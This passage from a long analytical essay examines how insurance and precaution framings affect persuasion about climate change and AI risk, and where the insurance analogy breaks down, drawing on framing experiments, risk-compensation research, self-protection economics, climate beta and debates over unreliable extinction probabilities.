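The second experiment involved 45 people. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that half of them unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world is just, and the other half unscrambled sentences suggesting that it isn't. Everyone then watched the same two campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Afterwards, people who had read that the world is just were 29% more sceptical than the other group and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. Nobody watched a calmer video, so the experiment compared audiences rather than messages. With about 22 people per group, it also couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than nearly all the message effects in the climate experiments discussed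 earlier.

Feinberg and Willer later questioned their own findings. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, called the original experiments underpowered and proposed repeating them with a total of 6,860 participants. Leka and Furnham (2024), in *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, measured belief in a just world and other traits in 502 European adults and found that political ideology predicted scepticism most consistently. They didn't test any messages, but their result gives some reason to doubt that belief in a just world is the main source of resistance.

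Larger experiments have found that messages about dire effects have both benefits and drawbacks. In the 63-country megastudy, these messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other messages did, Anthropocene reports. They also reduced sceptics' support for climate policy. A campaign that judges its messages by how often people share them might therefore choose one that loses support among the people it most needs to persuade.

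But stronger language doesn't always do harm. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* included a second version of its message, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis. The two versions worked equally well.

Experiments on fear have not given consistent results either. Rode and Ditto, in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, cite a review of fear appeals on many subjects, which found that they change attitudes, especially when people also learn what they can do about the threat. For climate change, Rode and Ditto found mixed results and no emotional approach that clearly works for everyone or for sceptics. In one 2018 experiment, a threatening message increased perceived risk and willingness to take part in activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young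 Adults*, repeated that experiment with the same materials and did not reproduce its main effects.

Reactance doesn't depend on fear either. Rode and Ditto mention a few studies in which messages about scientific agreement seemed to backfire among conservatives, in some cases by increasing reactance, though several others found no backlash. Such messages aren't frightening, so people who resist them may be objecting to pressure to defer to experts. An insurance message might avoid this because it appeals to readers' own habits, but it could provoke reactance if readers feel the speaker is calling them irresponsible.

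### Threat, opportunity and despair

In a larger study in October 2020, researchers showed 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States five pairs of messages each. Some messages called climate change the greatest threat, while others called tackling it the greatest opportunity. Participants chose the message in each pair that made them more likely to support climate policy.

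Opportunity did better in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, threat did better in Germany, and there was no clear difference in India. Across the five countries, people who weren't concerned about climate change preferred opportunity more strongly than people who were. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates who want to reach sceptics without frightening them.

But participants were judging which message would persuade them, and they couldn't answer "neither". An insurance message doesn't fit either category, because it still describes a threat and asks people to pay for protection. It promises a smaller loss rather than the gain promised in these opportunity messages.

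Another survey experiment measured 1,760 Americans' support for the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that included $369 billion for climate measures. Some participants first read a fatalistic passage warning that climate change might soon outpace people's ability to adapt and that a mass extinction was under way. Independents who read it were less supportive of the law. Republicans and independents were also less supportive when the description of the law credited Democrats with passing it.

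Fatalistic messages differ from ordinary fear appeals because people who think it is too late have little reason to pay for protection. The insurance comparison should avoid this problem, since it only makes sense if there is still time to reduce the loss. An urgent message that describes the danger as severe but preventable should avoid it too.

### A calmer sentence about rain

Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier (2019), in *Framing Climate Uncertainty*, came closer to testing tone alone. They gave 385 Americans a statement about winter rain and snow in London by the 2050s, attributed to a member of the London Assembly. Of these, 204 read that precipitation "could have increased by as much as 32%", and 181 read that it was "very unlikely to have increased by more than 32%".

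People who read the calmer wording rated the consequences about a third of a standard deviation less severe. However, the two groups gave similar estimates of the increase itself, averaging 28% after the calmer wording and 29% after the more concerned wording.

Part of the difference may come from extra information in the calmer sentence rather than from its tone. The calmer sentence states that a larger increase is very unlikely, while the other states only that 32% is possible.

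In a separate experiment, Kause and colleagues asked 512 people to choose one of the sentences to send to a friend. Almost three quarters chose "as much as". Democrats and people who expected severe consequences were more likely to choose it. The wording is therefore some evidence of what the speaker believes. A listener who hears a comparison with fire insurance might likewise infer that the speaker considers the disaster unlikely.

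The idea for the research came from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had noticed that journalists were much more interested when he said a figure "could be as high as" some number than when he said it was unlikely to be higher than that number. If journalists generally react this way, calmer language may get less coverage even if readers prefer it.

Kause and colleagues didn't ask whether the speaker seemed trustworthy or prone to exaggeration, or measure support for a policy. The calmer wording may have made the speaker seem more credible and the danger less serious, but their experiment could detect only the change in perceived danger.

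### Three meanings of "ordinary"

When advocates say that comparing precaution to insurance makes it feel ordinary, they could mean that the comparison makes the speaker seem more reasonable, the measure more normal or the danger smaller. A single message could have all three effects, and not all of them would help the advocates' case.

A speaker who concedes that a disaster is unlikely may seem more reasonable, and people who might otherwise dismiss the warning as exaggerated may be willing to hear more. But alarming information can also make a warning more credible. In the Engagious groups, talk of future AI risks stopped sounding like fearmongering after participants heard about an alarming real incident.

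A measure can seem more normal if it resembles something people already accept. Rode and Ditto describe experiments in which people supported a charge more when researchers called it a "carbon offset" instead of a "carbon tax". In one experiment, the new name eliminated the political divide over regulating carbon. Advocates who call a tax an insurance premium hope for a similar effect, although the word "offset" doesn't compare the charge to a household purchase.

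A related approach presents pro-environmental change as patriotic and as a way to preserve the current way of life. An early study reported that this removed resistance among people who strongly defend the existing system. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a later replication attempt that found limited and mixed support, so describing a change as familiar may not be enough to make people see it that way.

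How normal a measure seems can also affect what people believe about the danger. Rode and Ditto cite an experiment in which Republicans were less sceptical about climate change after reading about a free-market solution than after reading about government regulation. If people deny a problem partly because they dislike the proposed solution, describing the solution as a modest insurance premium might make them more willing to accept the danger is real.

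A familiar comparison could also make the danger seem smaller. A house fire is terrible for a family, but the town recovers, and most insured people never have one. Readers might feel some of the same reassurance about a climate or AI catastrophe. Kause and colleagues found that calmer wording lowered perceived severity. Rode and Ditto describe an optimistic climate message that made people more hopeful but lowered their perception of the risk and did not make them more motivated to act.

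Suppose the household from the earlier examples has wealth of 100, thinks it faces a 5% chance of losing 90, and can buy complete protection for 8. It would pay up to 10.9, so it buys. If a calm message leads it to think the loss would be 70 instead, the most it would pay falls to 5.8, and it declines. It may still consider the speaker reasonable and the precaution normal, but it no longer thinks the danger justifies the price.

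The comparison could instead remind people of a danger they weren't thinking about. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how airlines came to avoid the word "safe" in their advertising. By the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work, which might make people think of crashes. Pan Am advertised its security during the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the disaster finally persuaded the industry to drop the word "safe". Gioino argues that Anthropic's constant talk about safety leads the public to associate AI with danger.

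This story is about marketing and doesn't test any messages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blames the public's negative view of AI on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. Airlines want passengers to forget about crashes, but an advocate for AI testing needs people to think about the risk long enough to support a rule.

### How to tell the effects apart

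A test that measured only support for a policy could miss all of this. An insurance comparison might raise support by four percentage points because the speaker seems more reasonable, but lower it by four because the danger seems smaller. Researchers would then find no change and might conclude that the comparison does nothing, although a version that kept the danger vivid could have raised support.

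| Possible effect | Questions to ask readers | Expected difference from the plain message |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker seems more reasonable | Is the speaker exaggerating? Do you trust them? Did you feel pressured? | Less exaggeration and pressure, more trust |
| The measure seems more normal | Is this an ordinary step or an extreme one? | More people call it ordinary |
| The danger seems smaller | How likely is the disaster? How bad would it be? | Lower estimates or less concern |

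Researchers should ask people for both numbers and ratings, because only the ratings changed in the experiment by Kause and colleagues. They should also ask how frightened people feel, because fear may fall without any change in beliefs about the danger.

These questions alone could not establish which effect changed people's views on policy. Readers who already like a policy may say that its supporters are reasonable, so a link between trust and support doesn't prove that trust came first. A better test would vary the message itself. Researchers could give four groups the same case for AI testing, with or without an insurance comparison, and with or without a clear statement of how likely and how severe the disaster might be. If the comparison lowers support only when the message leaves the danger vague, the probable reason is that it makes the danger seem smaller.

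Such a test would need a large sample, because detecting a difference in the comparison's effect between the two versions takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Every group would also need to see the same policy at the same stated cost, because a comparison with insurance may otherwise lead people to imagine a small premium.

### Does protection encourage risk?

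Precautions can also lead people to take more risks because they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman accepted that American car safety rules made crashes less deadly, but argued that drivers responded by driving more dangerously. He estimated that the rules had not reduced total road deaths, because more pedestrian deaths offset any lives saved inside cars.

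Suppose a precaution prevents a share e of the harm if nobody changes their behaviour, and people then increase the risky activity by a share c. The harm that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

(1 − e) × (1 + c)

If seat belts halve the chance of dying in a crash and drivers have 10% more crashes, the risk to people inside the car falls to 0.5 × 1.1, or 55% of its original level. Crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit. But belts don't protect pedestrians, so their risk rises by 10%.

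Peltzman's critics, including the epidemiologist Leon Robertson, disputed his statistical model. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied seat-belt use across American states and found that it reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

The studies of seat-belt laws described earlier are consistent with some risk compensation. If belts halve the chance of death and a law raises their use from 20% to 53%, deaths should fall by about 18%, but the median fall in those studies was 9%. Some of the most dangerous drivers may have ignored the law, which would explain a smaller fall without anyone driving worse. The figures for belt use and deaths also came from different sets of studies. Drivers may compensate a little, but the evidence doesn't support Peltzman's conclusion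 that compensation cancels the whole benefit.

With AI, the company is like the driver, and most of the public are more like pedestrians. A company that has to test its models might take more chances elsewhere, such as by releasing them sooner or giving them more autonomy. The weaker the precaution, the less extra risk-taking is needed to offset it. If testing prevented half of all dangerous releases, companies would have to double their risky activity to cancel the benefit, but if it prevented only a tenth, an 11% increase would be enough.

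A message could have a similar effect on voters even if no company changed its behaviour. Someone who hears that AI testing is like wearing a seat belt may support testing but also feel comfortable with faster development. To find out, researchers would have to ask people both whether they support testing and how quickly they want companies to build more powerful systems.

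## Where does the comparison with insurance break down?

The insurance comparison may be a poor argument even if it persuades people. Fire insurance makes sense because the premium is small and the policy pays out after a fire, when the household needs money most. The insurer can also spread the cost over many homes and knows roughly how often homes burn. Emissions cuts and AI safeguards lack at least some of these features.

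### Paying and losing anyway

Emissions cuts and AI tests are mostly self-protection, so people can pay for them and still suffer the whole loss.

This means that more cautious people do not always want more precaution. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, a 1984 working paper published in a journal the next year, Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed that more risk-averse people want more self-insurance but not necessarily more self-protection. Peter illustrates why with someone who has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. By spending 30, they can reduce that chance to 35%. Their wealth averages 135 either way, so a person with no risk aversion wouldn't care which they chose. Someone with logarithmic utility would turn the offer down, because it lowers their worst outcome from 100 to 70, although it also makes that outcome less likely.

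The best reply to Dionne and Eeckhoudt starts from the fact that a 65% chance is far higher than the odds of an unlikely catastrophe. Peter reports that Jullien and colleagues found in 1999 that more risk-averse people do spend more on self-protection if the chance of loss is small enough. Hofmann, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, reports the same condition for people who can also save.

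What counts as small enough depends on people's attitudes to risk and on how much they would have left after the disaster. The table shows the most that each of three households would pay if it had 100 and could lose 99. The most cautious household has the utility function −1/c, which reproduced Weitzman's example earlier.

| Household | Full cover against a 1% risk | Halving a 1% risk | Halving a 1-in-10,000 risk |
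|---|---|---|---|
| Not risk averse | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Logarithmic utility | 4.50 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| More risk averse | 49.7 | 0.495 | 0.29 |

When the risk is 1%, the most cautious household would give up half its wealth for full insurance. But it would pay no more than a risk-neutral household for a measure that halves the risk, because paying would leave it with only about 0.5 instead of 1 if the measure failed. When the risk is 1 in 10,000, more cautious households would pay more to halve it, as intuition suggests.

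The difficulty is serious only if survivors would badly miss the money, so Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result matters most for disasters that leave them with almost nothing. A country that had spent 1% of its income on emissions cuts would hardly notice the expense after a moderate loss, and after extinction nobody would be left to notice it. The expense of a precaution against extinction is therefore felt only if the precaution works, much as a client pays some lawyers only if they win, an arrangement that economists have also modelled as self-protection. The result also matters more when people can't be sure that a precaution works, as with an AI test that might miss dangerous behaviour. Peter notes that such doubts make the link between caution and spending even less predictable.

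### Everyone's house at once

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a fire each year, expects 100 claims a year. If the fires are independent, the number of claims will be between about 80 and 120 in 95 years out of 100, so the insurer can charge slightly more than the expected loss and almost always have enough to pay. Now suppose that all 10,000 houses would burn in the same fire, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected number of claims is still 100 a year, but the insurer would need about a hundred years of premiums in reserve to pay all 10,000 claims at once.

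A global catastrophe is more like the single event. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls existential risk an extreme case of the "judgment-proof" problem, in which whoever is liable cannot pay. Governments have covered risks that private insurers could not, including terrorism and nuclear accidents, but Trout points out that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either.

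Research on AI liability insurance suggests that the comparison breaks down for catastrophic risks, which policies typically exclude, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout, who worked for an AI insurer when writing the article, lists the size, concentration, frequency and novelty of losses among the factors that affect how well insurers can control a risk. Insurers can best price frequent, separate and fairly small losses, such as claims from customers who received bad advice from a company's chatbot. Even those claims could arrive together if thousands of companies relied on the same faulty model.

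Independent house fires barely change a country's total wealth from year to year, so the country has little reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid them. But it cannot spread a loss that strikes everyone at once, so it has more reason to pay to prevent one. The limits of the insurance comparison are therefore not a reason to do less about catastrophes.

Trout's 2024 proposal relies on prevention despite being called an insurance programme. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of its risk, and the government would ideally spend the money on projects such as safety research. A fee that fell as a company reduced its risk would encourage it to take care, even though nobody could collect on the policy after an extinction. By contrast, American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave them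 no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it.

### Does precaution help people when they are poor?

Fire insurance pays a household when it has just become poorer and each dollar matters more. Suppose people in the future will have either 100 or 50, with equal odds, and a precaution will give them an extra 10 in one of the two cases. With logarithmic utility, the extra 10 is worth nearly twice as much when they have 50 as when they have 100.

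Emissions cuts may instead help most when people are rich. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) explain in *The climate beta* that faster technological progress makes people richer but also increases emissions, warming and the damage from each extra ton of carbon dioxide. Cutting emissions then prevents more damage in the futures where people can most easily afford the damage.

Dietz and colleagues tested whether cutting emissions works like insurance by estimating beta, the percentage by which the benefits of cutting emissions rise when total consumption is 1% higher. A negative beta would mean that cutting emissions helps most in poor futures, as insurance does. They ran 50,000 simulations of DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, with ten uncertain quantities, and found a beta between 0.9 and 1 for the rest of this century. They concluded that cutting emissions has no insurance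 value against swings in total future consumption and makes those swings larger.

That conclusion weakens the comparison with insurance but not the case for emissions cuts. Investors usually demand a higher return from an asset that does well when everything else does. Using returns from American financial markets, Dietz and colleagues would discount benefits by 1.6% a year at a beta of zero and 6.4% at a beta of 1. A benefit of $100 in 50 years would be worth about $45 today at the lower rate and $4.50 at the higher one. But a higher beta also makes the expected benefits grow faster as the economy grows. The researchers found that this outweighs the heavier discounting, so a higher beta makes emissions cuts more valuable.

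The sign of beta depends on what people are most uncertain about. If they knew how fast the economy would grow but not how strongly the climate would respond to emissions, beta would be negative, because a stronger response would make them poorer and emissions cuts more useful. It would be about −19 if damage came to 5% of output. Two earlier studies found a negative beta because they left out uncertainty about growth.

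The estimate of around 1 also rests on the assumption that damage tends to grow in proportion to the economy. Dietz and colleagues say the evidence for this is very thin. If a given amount of warming did the same damage whatever the size of the economy, beta would be lower.

An advocate can also reply that beta summarises all possible futures, while the insurance argument concerns the few in which warming ruins people. The simulations did allow for very high climate sensitivity and steeply rising damage, so this reply holds only if catastrophes are worse or more likely than those simulated. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that economists would need a new version of beta to deal fully with fat tails.

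AI may follow the same pattern, since faster progress could bring both more wealth and more danger. Extinction is an exception, because it leaves people with nothing, however rich they were before.

### Odds without records

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that these estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Nobody has a comparable set of past cases for human extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the odds of a large asteroid impact by combining records of small impacts with physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

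That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ too widely for an insurer to set a premium from them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The household with 100 and a possible loss of 90 would pay at most 0.6 for complete protection at the lower probability and 24 at the higher.

Trusting the forecasters with the best records doesn't easily settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of everything, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the second was worse. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on ordinary events and still greatly exaggerate the odds of rare ones.

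Their objection is partly about democracy. They think a government that restricts what people may build has to justify the restriction to those who lose by it, and that a guess isn't enough. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and instead choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Trout's proposed fee is open to the same criticism. It relies on a survey that rewards experts for honest answers, but those answers are still guesses.

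The main reply is that people who don't know the odds have more reason to be careful. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 10% should act as if it were about 5%, because the higher figure accounts for nearly all of the average. The New Republic's *Why the Decision to Tackle Climate Change Isn’t as Simple as Al Gore Says* quotes a 2010 passage in which the economist Paul Krugman argued that uncertainty about climate change strengthens the case for action. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what justifies giving the 10% figure any weight. The disagreement is therefore about whether an expert's unexplained estimate counts as evidence, which the comparison with insurance can't resolve.

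A reader commenting on their essay also points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that limits on AI development are unnecessary, or that they would increase the danger, as the essay says. The commenter agrees that policies should be useful if the risk is negligible, but asks whether they shouldn't also be useful if it is high.

The economist Charles Manski defends the comparison. Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that there would be no market for insurance if people could predict the future with certainty. This is true, but insurers still need to know roughly how often losses happen. Manski also objects to false precision on both sides of the climate debate. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) calls firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". The forum post's 2.76%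 chance of destruction by AI looks like an example.

Manski and his colleagues recommend a method that doesn't use probabilities, called minimax regret. For each policy, a planner works out how far it falls short of the best choice in each scenario, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose the household could pay 8 for complete protection against a loss of 90. Declining would leave it 82 worse off than paying if the disaster happened, while paying would leave it only 8 worse off than declining if nothing happened. By this rule it should pay, and it should accept any price up to 45, half the possible loss.

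In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad compared 43 policies under six climate models and seven discount rates. The results favoured a relatively low discount rate, which gives more weight to damage in the distant future.

But the planner still has to decide which scenarios to include. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that nothing justifies assuming that one of the six climate models is correct. For AI, the result would depend largely on whether extinction was included. If it was, the household would accept a price of up to 45 whether the odds of extinction were one in ten or one in a billion.

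### Which disasters deserve a premium?

Jim Manzi, then a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that emissions were warming the planet but rejected the insurance argument. *Tom Friedman Has a Standing Invitation to My Weekly Poker Game* (Manzi, 2009) responds to a columnist who wrote that he buys insurance against any irreversible, potentially catastrophic problem with even a 1% chance of happening. Manzi argued that a society can spend so much on flood insurance that it has no money left for fire insurance. He also listed other threats that could kill hundreds of millions of people, including a regional nuclear war and an engineered pandemic.

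He estimated the premium in The New Republic the following year, using figures from the economist William Nordhaus. He calculated that a perfectly run global carbon tax strict enough to keep carbon dioxide below 420 parts per million would cost about $14 trillion more than its expected benefits, or roughly a year of American output at the time. He saw no principled point at which to stop cutting emissions, because any lower level would be safer still.

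Insurance normally costs more than the expected loss, so the $14 trillion is not by itself an objection. The issue is whether protection against the worst outcomes is worth that much extra. Manzi thought it wasn't, because the catastrophic warming that Weitzman feared lay outside the range of the IPCC's published forecasts. He dismissed Weitzman's odds as "armchair climate science". The journalist Bradford Plumer responded in The New Republic's *Is Climate Change Worth Tackling?* that climate scientists were studying such outcomes too. He cited a paper that found a roughly 5% chance that warming could make vast regions, such as most of India, uninhabitable.

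Plumer also disputed the size of the premium, arguing that environmental rules had usually cost less than opponents predicted and that a carbon tax could replace part of the tax on wages. He added that world output is a poor measure of the loss, because the 81 poorest countries, with 2.8 billion people, produced only about 5% of that output.

Manzi's most general objection also applies to AI. In The New Republic's *Taking on Ezra Klein Now*, he wrote that the argument for a carbon tax would equally justify spending a quarter of the world's output each year on asteroid defence. Nordhaus had similarly criticised Weitzman's dismal theorem. According to Econlib, he said the theorem implied that the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, and his list of other conceivable disasters included "runaway computer systems".

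On Manzi's own asteroid figures, weighing cost against expected deaths supports a small programme to prevent impacts but rules out an enormous one. He gave the chance of an impact that would kill a large share of humanity as 1 in 10,000 per century, and cited an estimate that spending $1 billion a year would reduce it by 90%. If such an impact killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, and the programme would prevent 900 of them at about $1.1 million each. That is much less than the $10 million or so that the United States considers worth spending to prevent one death. Spending a quarter of world output, more than $15 trillion a year, could prevent at most 1,000 expected deaths a year, at over $15 billion each.

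But this calculation works only because astronomers can estimate the odds. An advocate who answers Narayanan and Kapoor by giving up on probabilities can no longer use this answer to Manzi. To keep it, the advocate has to defend at least a rough range of odds and show how much a particular measure would reduce them.

Manzi proposed funding technology that could help if warming turned out much worse than expected. This is also a kind of insurance, and it is close to the research that Manne and Richels recommended. Plumer answered that people who refused to deal with large threats because other threats might appear would never deal with any. The two men disagreed mainly about which protection to buy and how much.

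Another difficulty is political. Marginal Revolution's *Critique of Marty Weitzman on uncertainty* (2008) argues that governments are bad at getting people to pay large costs every year against an unlikely event, because politicians can only show voters that things didn't get worse. Fire insurance has the same drawback, but according to George Bernstein it became common because lenders required it. AI testing that delays a release by a few weeks may be a small enough burden to avoid this problem, but a pause lasting many years would not be.

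### What survives

| Objection | What the comparison gets wrong | What remains of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention pays no compensation | People can pay and still suffer the full loss | Lowering a small chance of ruin can be worth more than the expected loss |
| The loss strikes everyone at once | No insurer could spread the cost or pay the claims | Society has more reason to prevent a loss it cannot share |
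| Emissions cuts may help most when people are rich | They may not make future incomes steadier | They can still be a good investment, and may protect against the worst futures |
| Nobody has loss records for AI extinction | Nobody can calculate a fair premium | People can act before they know the odds, most easily when a measure is cheap or useful anyway |
| Any imaginable disaster could justify a premium | The word "insurance" sets no limit on spending | A specific measure can be worth buying if its cost is reasonable for the risk it removes |
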